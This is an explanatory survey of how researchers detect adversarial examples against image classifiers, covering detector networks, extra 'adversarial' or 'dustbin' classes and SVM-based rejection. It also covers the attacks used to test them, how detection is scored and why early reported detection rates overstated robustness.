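# Auxiliary detector networks and extra-class rejection for adversarial examples

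## What does it mean to detect an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Detecting one means noticing the change, or some trace of it, before anyone acts on the model's answer. Most of the research deals with images. Two recurring designs are a separate detector network, which outputs how likely an input is to be adversarial, and an extra class, which the classifier learns to choose for adversarial inputs. Both let a system reject an input that an ordinary classifier would have to label.

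### Classifiers

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. A neural network does this in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and, in most of the networks discussed here, sets anything negative to zero (the ReLU function). The outputs of a layer are its activations, and they serve as inputs to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $Z(x)$ for an input $x$. The softmax function then converts them to positive numbers that add up to 1:

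$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

$F(x)_i$ is usually read as the probability of class $i$, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest value. Softmax exaggerates differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 5 become probabilities of about 0.993 and 0.007, and widening the gap further, even by a large amount, hardly changes the probabilities.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Nearly every attack starts by running the same computation with the weights fixed to find how the loss would change with each pixel.

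Most of the experiments use three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and a plain network classifies more than 99% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Small changes and how to measure them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network label it differently. For every network they studied, they always found a change that people could hardly see. Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely legible but still left 51% of them correctly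 classified. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced the attacked networks' accuracy to zero. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images. This property, called transferability, lets an attacker prepare an image on one network and use it against another.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains the effect of small perturbations by how they add up across many inputs. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If an attacker moves every input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. This total can be large even when each change is tiny, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues,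 2017) recounts an objection from Tanay and Griffin that the unit's ordinary activation also grows with $n$, so size alone explains little. Tanay and Griffin instead blamed class boundaries that run close to the data at a slight tilt. Neither account guarantees that perturbations have a regularity a detector can learn, which detection requires.

A perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change an attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm and the pixel scale. The L-infinity norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, L2 measures the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and L0 counts the pixels that differ. Pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, but many papers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so an L-infinity budget of 8 in one paper is 0.031 in another. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*,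 Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used 8 (on the 255 scale) for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 (on the unit scale, about 76 of 255) for MNIST, and both became common choices. The MNIST budget is tolerable only because the images are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the digits.

Metzen and colleagues worked with smaller changes on CIFAR-10, from 1 to 4 under L-infinity and from 20 to 80 under L2. These L2 distances are small, since changing all 3,072 values in an image by 1 already gives an L2 distance of about 55. For ImageNet photographs, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, judged that people perceive L-infinity changes of up to 16 as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. No norm matches human perception exactly, and a budget can be too large to be meaningful. An attacker who may move each pixel by more than half its range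 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step. With $J$ for the loss and $y$ for the correct label,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. On one ImageNet photograph, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, changed the predicted label. The method takes little compute but is rather crude, since it assumes the loss is linear across the whole perturbation budget.

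In the basic iterative method, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times, changing each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale and then clipping any pixel that had moved outside the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD), as Mądry and colleagues ran it, is the same loop from a random starting point inside the budget. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images per dataset, and the final losses were close together, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence is limited to one loss function on one classifier, and an attacker who must also get past a detector has a different function to optimise.

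The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) makes large changes to a few pixels. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues computed how much raising each pair of pixels would increase the output for a chosen target class and decrease the outputs for the other classes. The attack changes the pair with the strongest combined effect, recomputes, and repeats until the network predicts the target class. On MNIST it reached the target class 97% of the time while changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

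*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the class boundary nearest to an image. It approximates the classifier around the image as linear, which gives an exact formula for the shortest step across a boundary. It takes that step, approximates again from the new point, and stops when the real classifier's prediction changes. The resulting perturbations were about a fifth the size of those from FGSM, and on ImageNet about a tenth or less.

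The Carlini-Wagner attack became the standard test for detectors. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set no budget in advance. Their L2 version searches for an $x'$ that minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x')$$

$$\ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $t$ is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second is a margin, the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. If those logits are 12 and 9, the margin is 3, and the search reduces it. With $\kappa = 0$, the term stops falling when the margin reaches zero, so the image ends up barely across the boundary. With $\kappa = 20$, the term keeps falling until the target leads by 20. Such high-confidence examples lie further from the original and transfer better to other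 networks.

The constant $c$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. If it is too small, the image does not move and keeps its label. If it is too large, the search changes the label quickly but ends further from the original image than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore found $c$ by binary search, separately for each image. Using logits also helps, because for a loss built on the softmax probabilities they measured an average gradient of about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial one, and no single $c$ can suit both.

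### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious defence is a classifier that labels altered inputs correctly, but attempts to build one had a poor record up to 2017. The best-known was defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (July 2016), Carlini and Wagner showed that it worked mainly by making the inputs to the softmax larger, which made the standard attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. They scaled those inputs back down, made two other small changes, and got the network to assign their chosen wrong label to 96.4% of MNIST images. Their later attack, whose formula appears above, succeeded every time.

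Adversarial training means training on attacks recomputed against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD. In June 2017, training on PGD itself gave 89.3% accuracy under attack on MNIST and 45.8% on CIFAR-10, so the network still misclassified most CIFAR-10 images under attack. The first detector papers were already out by then.

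A system that detects adversarial examples doesn't need to recover the true label, provided it can stop and pass the case on. Metzen and colleagues had in mind a semi-autonomous machine that warns a person of possible tampering and hands over control, and a face-recognition system that calls in a human to check an identity. This assumes that someone can take over in time and that alarms are rare enough that people don't learn to ignore them.

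Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, gave a more theoretical reason for optimism. They wrote that earlier defences "all fail to adapt" when the attack changes. But they argued that adversarial examples of a class must follow a different distribution from the training examples of that class, since otherwise the classifier would get them right, and that a statistical test can find this difference. The argument is sound, but it does not show that the difference is visible in a single image (their own test needed batches of around 50) or that it stays the same from one attack to the next. An attacker can also try to shrink the difference. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which dates back to 2013, had already added a term to their attack that pulls the altered input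 towards regions dense with legitimate examples.

### Scoring a detector

A detector outputs a number, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system rejects the input. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the system rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it rejects. A lower threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. A detector that guesses at random traces the diagonal, and the area under the curve runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

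Early papers often gave a single accuracy figure instead. Metzen and colleagues, who called theirs detectability, made an adversarial version of every test image, mixed the two sets and measured the fraction that the detector labelled correctly. Random guessing scores 0.5. On such a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images let through. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, retrained two of the early detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that flagging 70% of adversarial images meant flagging 40% of clean ones. The resulting accuracy of 0.65 sounds mediocre, but a system that flags 40% of clean images would be useless in practice.

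A balanced test set makes a detector look better than it would in use, because real traffic is mostly clean. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 99 attacks and raises 999 false alarms. Clean data can also drift away from the detector's training data. In *Shapes are not enough* (2026), a detector trained only on simulated particle-physics events accepted about 80% of clean events at strict thresholds, and it flagged some real, unaltered events as adversarial.

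Detection results also depend on which altered images are included. None of the budget-limited attacks is certain to change the label, so a test set may include altered images that the classifier still gets right, and flagging those counts as a successful detection. When the attacker also tries to evade the detector, it can do so perfectly by leaving the image untouched, and the detector is then penalized for missing an image that doesn't fool the classifier. For those tests, Metzen and colleagues counted only the altered images that did fool the classifier.

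### What the attacker knows

Each of these scores depends on who made the test images. Biggio and colleagues distinguished an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has the trained model, from one with limited knowledge, who knows the type of model and the features it uses but has neither the trained model nor its training data. Carlini and Wagner applied this distinction to detectors in 2017 and added a weaker, zero-knowledge attacker, who doesn't know a detector exists and uses a fixed attack on the classifier alone. Their perfect-knowledge attacker has the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and designs an adaptive attack to fool both. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, trains a substitute on similar data, attacks the substitute, and relies on transferability.

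Carlini and Wagner treated resistance to the fixed attack as the minimum requirement for any detector. The limited-knowledge test is informative only for a detector that resists the fixed attack but not the adaptive one. If the fixed attack already succeeds, a stronger one is unnecessary, and if an attacker with full access fails, one with partial access will too.

How much an attacker should be assumed to know depends partly on how the system is deployed. Metzen and colleagues observed that a classifier's predictions often have to reach its users, and so its attackers, while a detector's output can stay inside the system. Access to the detector is therefore a stronger assumption than access to the classifier, but they still tested against an attacker who had both. Keeping the detector secret also gives limited protection, because an attacker who knows the training procedure and has similar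 data can train a substitute.

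## How is a network built to flag adversarial inputs?

To build a detector, researchers usually train an ordinary classifier, run a known attack on its training images, and keep the altered images as labelled examples of what to reject. Some then train a second network on these examples, some add a class for them to the classifier itself, and some train a simpler statistical model on the classifier's activations. Two of the designs below need no adversarial examples.

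### A second network

Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained the detector separately from the classifier. They trained a classifier on clean images and attacked it to make an adversarial copy of every training and test image. They then labelled the clean training images 0 and the adversarial ones 1, and trained a second network to tell them apart from the pixels alone. This detector filters inputs before they reach the classifier. The classifier itself is unchanged, and its accuracy on clean images is 99.1% on MNIST, 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and 93.8% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

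The main attack was FGSM, with the gradient computed from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, because earlier work had found that using the true label can leak it into the perturbation. A detector of this kind has no information about how the classifier responds to an image. It can only learn the marks that an attack leaves on the pixels, so it will flag a marked image whether or not the classifier gets it wrong.

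Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to the inside of the classifier, so it takes activations as input instead of the image. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They trained it on 45,000 images, kept the version that did best on another 5,000, and got 91.3% accuracy on the test set. They then froze the classifier's weights and used one attack to make an adversarial version of every training image, which gave 90,000 images, half clean (labelled 0) and half adversarial (labelled 1). The detector is a small convolutional network that outputs $p_{adv}$, the estimated probability that the image is adversarial. They trained it for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with the cross-entropy loss. For an output of 0.9, this loss is about 0.11 if the image is adversarial and 2.3 if it is clean.

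Freezing the classifier's weights leaves its predictions unchanged. It also keeps the training set valid, because the attacks were aimed at those weights. Because half the training images are adversarial, $p_{adv}$ can be read as a probability only for traffic with the same proportion. Real traffic is mostly clean, so the operator has to account for the lower proportion of adversarial images when setting the threshold.

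Metzen and colleagues experimented with attaching the detector at different points in the classifier, which they labeled AD(i), with higher numbers deeper in the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, called feature maps, whose cells correspond to places in the image. In this classifier the early feature maps have the full 32 by 32 resolution, and the network halves it twice before the output. The detector has two pooling layers, which shrink the maps further. Metzen and colleagues removed one of these layers for AD(3) and both for AD(4), because the classifier has already shrunk the maps by those points.

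The detector positions were compared with each attack's budget set to the smallest value that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. For FGSM and the iterative attacks, the best position was AD(2), after the first group of residual blocks. The proposed explanation is that the network has extracted fairly abstract features by that depth, but the feature maps still have their full resolution, so a faint pattern covering the whole image has not yet been averaged away. DeepFool does not fit this explanation, because its perturbations were detected best at the deepest position, AD(4), where the feature maps are coarsest.

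Metzen and colleagues also applied the method to larger photographs with a different classifier. They chose ten random ImageNet classes, including palace, joystick and bee, and kept only the logits for those classes from a pretrained VGG16 network. Based on preliminary experiments, they attached the detector after the fourth max-pooling layer. The detector has five convolutional layers with 196 feature maps each, then a layer that reduces the maps to class scores, an average over all positions, and a softmax. It trained for 500 epochs on attacks against only 10,000 images, and they did not tune the details. Against one weak version of the iterative attack, the detector never did better than chance. They blamed the optimiser, because a detector trained on a stronger version of the attack also detected the weaker one. Carlini and Wagner, who rebuilt the CIFAR-10 detector, tried several optimisers,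 settings and starting weights and also found the training very sensitive.

### An extra class

An extra class puts the detector into the classifier. Grosse and colleagues built one in four steps:

1. Train a classifier with $N$ classes on the clean data.
2. Attack this classifier on its own training inputs.
3. Give every altered input the label $N+1$, whichever attack produced it.
4. Train a new network with $N+1$ outputs on the clean and altered inputs together, in batches that are two thirds clean.

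Adversarial training also adds altered inputs to the training data, but it keeps their original labels. In this method, the network learns a single label for all altered inputs, so a truck photo altered to be classified as an airplane belongs in the same class as a cat photo altered to be classified as a dog. The attacks in step 2 target only the first network, so training includes no attacks on the network that the operator will use.

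Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats, dogs and birds and has a fourth output for adversarial inputs. It receives a clean picture of a cat and an altered one, and produces these invented logits, with the softmax probabilities in brackets:

| Input | Cat | Dog | Bird | Adversarial | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 6 (93.0%) | 2 (1.7%) | 1 (0.6%) | 3 (4.6%) | accepted as cat |
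| Altered cat | 2 (0.6%) | 5 (11.8%) | 1 (0.2%) | 7 (87.4%) | rejected |

Without the fourth output, the altered cat would have come out as a dog with a probability of 94%. The new output takes probability away from the other three but leaves their order alone. (In practice the retraining shifts the other logits too.)

The network outputs the class with the highest logit, so there is no threshold to set. With logits of 4, 3.5, 1 and 3, it would classify a picture as a cat, at 49% probability, and accept it despite an 18% probability that it is adversarial. A stricter operator can add a constant to the fourth logit, the adversarial one, before comparing. Adding 2 would reject this third picture and still accept the clean cat. Grosse and colleagues added no constant.

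The extra class lowered accuracy on clean data. For an MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, accuracy fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, so the network made 1.5 to 2.5 times as many errors. Part of the increase in errors came from the network putting about 0.5% of clean digits in the extra class. On DREBIN, a collection of Android apps used to test malware detection, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 97.5%. On a small dataset for recognising breast cancer from five blood serum measurements, it fell from 95.4% to 93.4%.

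These figures count every rejection of a clean input as a mistake, which is a little harsh. When the extra class was trained on JSMA examples, it took in many of the clean digits that the network would otherwise have misread, which is an improvement if the system passes rejected inputs to a person. This did not happen after training on FGSM examples. The researchers took the difference as a hint that JSMA examples lie between the classes while FGSM examples lie off to one side.

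### Other ways to fill the extra class

An extra class trained on two attacks covers only the kinds of input that those attacks produce. Grosse and colleagues noted that one could in theory train it on samples from everywhere outside the real classes, but that this is infeasible in practice. Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018) looked for a feasible substitute in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*. An ordinary classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, including the huge regions where it has no training data. Their extra class, which they called a dustbin, was meant to cover those regions, and they obtained its training samples without running any attack.

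Most of the training images for the dustbin class are natural images of other things. For MNIST, these are letters from A to J in various typefaces. For CIFAR-10, they come from CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, with groups such as vehicles removed because they overlap with the CIFAR-10 classes. Candidate sets were compared by running each one through the ordinary classifier and counting how many images landed in each class. The set that spread most evenly was preferred, because outliers that all land in a few classes leave the regions around the other classes uncovered. Most of the SVHN house numbers fell into about five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, while the CIFAR-100 images spread more widely.

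The rest of the dustbin class consists of blends. Each blend is the pixel-by-pixel average of a training image and its nearest neighbour from a different class, with distance measured on the activations of the last convolutional layer. Blends lie roughly where the classifier has to switch from one class to the other, and many attacks end up there too. The CIFAR-10 network was trained on the 50,000 ordinary images plus 15,000 images from CIFAR-100 and 15,000 blends.

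Abbasi and colleagues reported clean accuracy, rejections and errors separately, and these show what the filler does:

| Extra class trained on | Clean CIFAR-10 images correct | Rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra class | 90.53% | – | 9.47% |
| Iterative FGSM examples | 91.66% | 0.10% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 88.58% | 5.69% | 5.73% |
| Blends | 90.38% | 1.55% | 8.07% |
| CIFAR-100 images and blends | 86.65% | 8.74% | 4.61% |

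Adding an output therefore does little harm by itself: with attack examples in the extra class, the network rejected one clean image in a thousand and was slightly more accurate than before. The harm comes from filling the class with photographs that resemble the real data. The combined dustbin reduced correct answers by 3.9 percentage points and wrong answers by 4.9, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. On MNIST, where letters are easier to tell from digits, the same design rejected only 0.08% of clean images.

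Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, trained a network on adversarial examples with an extra class called NULL. They made the target probability of NULL depend on the size of the change to the input, because clean test images always differ a little from the training images, and a network that learns to reject every altered input, however small the change, will also reject clean ones. The defence was for systems whose parameters the attacker cannot see.

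The researchers first trained the network on clean images for one epoch. They then tested how easily it could be fooled by changing one pixel at a time in each validation image until the predicted label changed. They used the results to set the NULL probability for altered images. For example, if 30% of the images changed label with at most 5% of their pixels altered, an image with 5% of its pixels altered got a NULL probability of 0.3. In the main 200-epoch phase, they trained on either the original or an altered version of each image, with equal odds. Each altered version had a random number of changed pixels, up to the number at which the NULL probability reaches 1.

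The remaining probability goes mostly to the true label. With $K$ ordinary classes and a smoothing constant $q$, the target for an altered image is

$$p_{true} = q\,(1-p_{NULL}), \qquad p_{other} = \frac{(1-q)(1-p_{NULL})}{K-1}$$

On MNIST they used $q = 0.9$, so an altered digit with a NULL probability of 0.3 has a target of 0.63 for its true label and about 0.008 for each of the nine others. The network learns to give a barely altered digit its true label and to label a heavily altered one NULL. Unlike Grosse and colleagues, they recomputed the attacks against the current network throughout training, using an attack that pushed probability towards the ordinary classes but not towards NULL. Clean accuracy rose slightly on MNIST, from 99.35% to 99.46%, and fell from 97.77% to 97.37% on a 43-class set of German traffic signs.

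### Support vector machines on the activations

Other researchers kept the classifier and replaced the detector network with a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier. A linear SVM multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results, and the sign of the sum gives the class. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel instead compares a new input with stored training examples, and close examples count far more than distant ones.

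Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, first tried principal component analysis (PCA), which ranks directions by how much the data vary along them. They applied it to the activations of one late layer of a VGG network for 50,000 clean ImageNet photographs and 4,000 adversarial ones. The two kinds overlapped in the top directions, but some adversarial images lay five or ten standard deviations from the mean in the bottom ones, and a classifier that used the bottom directions separated the two kinds almost perfectly. Li and Li abandoned this classifier because those directions barely affect the network's answer, so an attacker who knew about the detector could remove the traces without weakening the attack.

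Their final design treats the output of each convolutional layer as a collection of samples, one for each position in the image, and summarises it with a few statistics per filter: the average size of the normalised PCA coefficients, the minimum and maximum, and the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. A chain of SVMs, one per layer, uses these statistics to classify the image. If the first SVM is confident that the image is clean, the system accepts it at once. Otherwise the image goes on to the next SVM, which also receives the statistics from earlier layers. The chain suits this problem because most clean images are easy to recognise. On VGG, the first layer alone could clear more than 80% of them.

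Li and Li's detector rejects an image only if every SVM in its chain flags it, so detection rates and false alarm rates both multiply. If each of ten SVMs flags 98% of the adversarial images it receives, the whole chain catches 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Carlini and Wagner, who later tested the design, describe the opposite rule, in which one SVM's rejection is enough. Under that rule, false alarms add up along the chain. Li and Li also expected minima, maxima and percentiles to stop gradient-based attacks because these functions are not smooth. This protection is weak, since a maximum still has a usable gradient with respect to the value that attains it.

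Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth (2017), in *SafetyNet*, made the activations discrete. They assumed that adversarial examples produce unusual patterns of activity in the late layers, and that it matters more which units are active than exactly how active they are. So they compared each activation with a threshold and kept only a 0 or a 1. Joosse (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attack Detectors using Formal Verification Methods*, gives an example: with a threshold of 0.43, the activations (0.2, 0, 0.6, 3.21, 0.3) become the code (0, 0, 1, 1, 0). An RBF-SVM then scores the code $c$ against stored codes $c_i$ from clean and adversarial images, with $y_i$ marking the kind, $\alpha_i$ and $b$ learned in training, and $\sigma$ a width:

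$$f(c) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \exp\left(-\frac{\|c - c_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + b$$

Each position in which two binary codes differ adds 1 to the squared distance. With a width of 0.5, a stored code that differs in one position counts for about 14% of a perfect match, and one that differs in ten positions counts for about two billionths. The score is deliberately practically flat far from every stored code, so a gradient attack has nothing to follow there. The thresholds would remove the gradient even if the score were not flat.

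In addition to checking the activations, Lu and colleagues rejected images on which the classifier was unsure. An attack such as DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it disturbs the activations very little but leaves the classifier with low confidence. The confidence check divides the second-highest class probability by the highest and, on CIFAR-10, rejects the image if the ratio is above 0.25. An image with 60% for dog and 15% for cat is exactly at the limit. Using both checks is meant to make evasion harder, because an attacker who raises the confidence has to disturb the activations more and is then more likely to fail the activation check. The confidence check alone rejected 7.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

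In *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019) trained SVMs to predict the ordinary classes, without using adversarial examples. They placed one RBF-SVM on each of three late layers and used a fourth to combine their scores. With an RBF kernel, the score of a class falls as an input moves away from the training examples of that class. An altered image that is far from all the training examples therefore gets low scores for every class, and the system rejects it if the highest score is no greater than a constant $\theta$. This is equivalent to adding an extra class whose score is always $\theta$. They set $\theta$ so that the system rejected 10% of clean images, and they counted those rejections as errors, so clean accuracy could not exceed 90%.

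### How the designs compare

The main differences are in what the detecting part takes as input and whether the builder has to touch the classifier.

| Design | Input to the detecting part | Examples of what to reject | Classifier retrained? | Can the label of an accepted input change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Pixels | Attacks on the classifier | No | No |
| Metzen and colleagues | Activations at one depth | Attacks on the classifier | No | No |
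| Li and Li | Statistics of the convolutional layers | Attacks on the classifier | No | No |
| Lu and colleagues | Late activations as codes, plus confidence | Attacks on the classifier | No | No |
| Sotgiu and colleagues | Activations at three depths | None | No | Yes, the SVMs assign it |
| Grosse and colleagues | Pixels, through the classifier's layers | Attacks on an earlier network | Yes | Yes |
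| Hosseini and colleagues | Pixels, through the classifier's layers | Attacks renewed during training | Yes | Yes |
| Abbasi and colleagues | Pixels, through the classifier's layers | Other images and blends | Yes | Yes |

A detector that leaves the classifier unchanged can lower clean accuracy only by rejecting images the classifier would have labelled correctly. If it rejects 1% of clean images, accuracy falls by at most one percentage point, and the operator can turn the detector off without affecting the classifier. Adding an extra class to the classifier can change any of its predictions, for better or worse, so anyone who has already tested the old network has to test the new one from scratch.

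An extra class adds almost no computation. On the MNIST network of Grosse and colleagues, it adds 1,024 weights and a constant. The branch that Metzen and colleagues used adds a small network but reuses the classifier's early layers, while the detector of Gong and colleagues has to process every image from raw pixels. Retraining the classifier changes what its activations mean, so the operator also has to retrain any detector that takes them as input. A detector that takes pixels as input would keep working to some extent, as long as attacks on the new classifier left similar marks on the images.

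In terms of what they compute, a detector network and an extra class are closer than the table suggests. Carlini and Wagner showed how to merge a classifier and a detector network into a single function with $N+1$ outputs. The first $N$ outputs are the classifier's own logits, unchanged. If $m(x)$ is the highest of these and $d(x)$ is the detector's logit (positive for adversarial), the extra output is

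$$m(x)\,\bigl(1 + d(x)\bigr)$$

Suppose a separate detector gives the altered cat, whose class logits are again 2, 5 and 1, a logit of 0.4. The fourth output is then 1.4 × 5 = 7, the highest of the four, so the system rejects the picture. For the clean cat, a detector logit of −0.5 gives 0.5 × 6 = 3, below the 6 for cat, so the picture passes. The extra-class network produced the same numbers. The formula works as long as the highest class logit is positive, and it lets an attacker use one attack on both designs.

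## Why were the first reported detection rates so high?

Researchers mostly tested the first detectors on the same attack that had produced the training examples, often with the same perturbation budget. This made the test easy, and most scores were excellent.

Gong and colleagues reported the highest of the early detection rates. FGSM had cut the accuracy of their classifiers to 2.1% on MNIST, 15.0% on CIFAR-10 and 24.5% on SVHN. Their detector network, which takes only pixels as input, correctly identified at least 99% of the clean images and at least 99% of the altered ones on all three datasets.

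Metzen and colleagues, whose detector reads the classifier's activations, measured its accuracy on an equal mix of clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was over 80% accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate for those that pushed it below 10%. Relative to how much they lowered the classifier's accuracy, FGSM examples were the easiest to detect and DeepFool examples the hardest. On ten ImageNet classes, the detector was at least 85% accurate against every attack except the iterative attack with an L2 budget of 400, where it did no better than chance. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for VGG16, that budget is equivalent to changing each color value by about 1 on the 0–255 scale.

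The extra class of Grosse and colleagues did almost as well on MNIST. After training on FGSM examples with an ε of 0.275, the network rejected 99.78% of FGSM examples at 0.2, 99.91% at 0.28 and all of them above 0.5. It rejected 83.76% of JSMA examples and misclassified nearly all the rest. Grosse and colleagues computed these attacks on the retrained network itself, which is a harder test than a fixed attack. When they computed the JSMA examples on an ordinary network instead, the extra class rejected 97%.

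The results on their other data were mixed. Every feature in DREBIN, the Android malware collection, is 0 or 1, so a simple check would find the fractional values that FGSM leaves. Even so, retraining with the extra class hardly changed the attack's success rate of about 92%. But the extra class rejected 98.6% of the JSMA examples made on the original DREBIN network.

### Smaller changes and other attacks

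Gong and colleagues also trained their detector on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples at an ε of 0.03, then varied the ε of the test attack. The detector flagged 99.97% of the altered images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. They noted that the detection rate was either near 1 or near 0 in all their experiments. They reported only the detector's accuracy for this test, so some of the missed images may not have fooled the classifier.

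Metzen and colleagues found the same asymmetry in a milder form. Detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on larger ones from the same attack, but the reverse usually failed. This makes sense if a larger ε produces the same pattern more strongly. A detector that picks up the faint pattern can also pick up the strong one, but training on the strong pattern doesn't require a detector to pick up fainter ones. The ImageNet attack that stayed at chance was an exception. A detector trained on it with a budget of 1,200 had 78% accuracy on the version with a budget of 400.

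Changing the attack algorithm had a similar effect. When Grosse and colleagues trained the extra class only on FGSM, it rejected 9.63% of JSMA examples and the other 90.37% fooled the network. Training only on JSMA worked much better: the extra class rejected 77% of FGSM examples at an ε of 0.1, 96.6% at 0.275 and 99.6% at 0.6. But Gong and colleagues' detector failed on FGSM when trained on JSMA, as well as the reverse, although training on a mixture of the two brought it back above 99% on each. They compared the two sets of adversarial images to CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which are so different that a model trained on one is useless on the other.

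Metzen and colleagues give the fullest comparison, using the ten ImageNet classes. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of a detector trained on one attack, measured on a test set in which half the images are clean.

| Trained on | FGSM | Iterative, L-infinity | Iterative, L2 | DeepFool, L2 | DeepFool, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative, L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
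| Iterative, L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The test set had only 500 clean images, so differences of a point or two mean little. The larger differences show that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. A detector trained on DeepFool scored at least 81% on every attack, while one trained on FGSM did little better than guessing on the L2 version of DeepFool. This pattern is not reliable, though, because on CIFAR-10 the DeepFool detectors transferred badly and the ones trained on the iterative attacks did relatively well on DeepFool.

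### What the detectors had learned

These failures suggest that each detector had learned the regular traces of one algorithm. On the black background of an MNIST digit, FGSM leaves a uniform grey speckle that no scanned digit has, while JSMA leaves only a few strongly changed pixels. A network that has learned to detect the speckle won't necessarily detect the isolated pixels.

Some of the traces that detectors pick up come from the dataset. Carlini and Wagner examined a test by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel that used principal component analysis on the pixels and separated clean from adversarial MNIST images very well. MNIST images are small digits centred on a larger grid, so the pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero. The last 74 of the 784 components consist mostly of these pixels and carry less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training data. Typical attacks change the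 border pixels slightly, which the test detects. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images.

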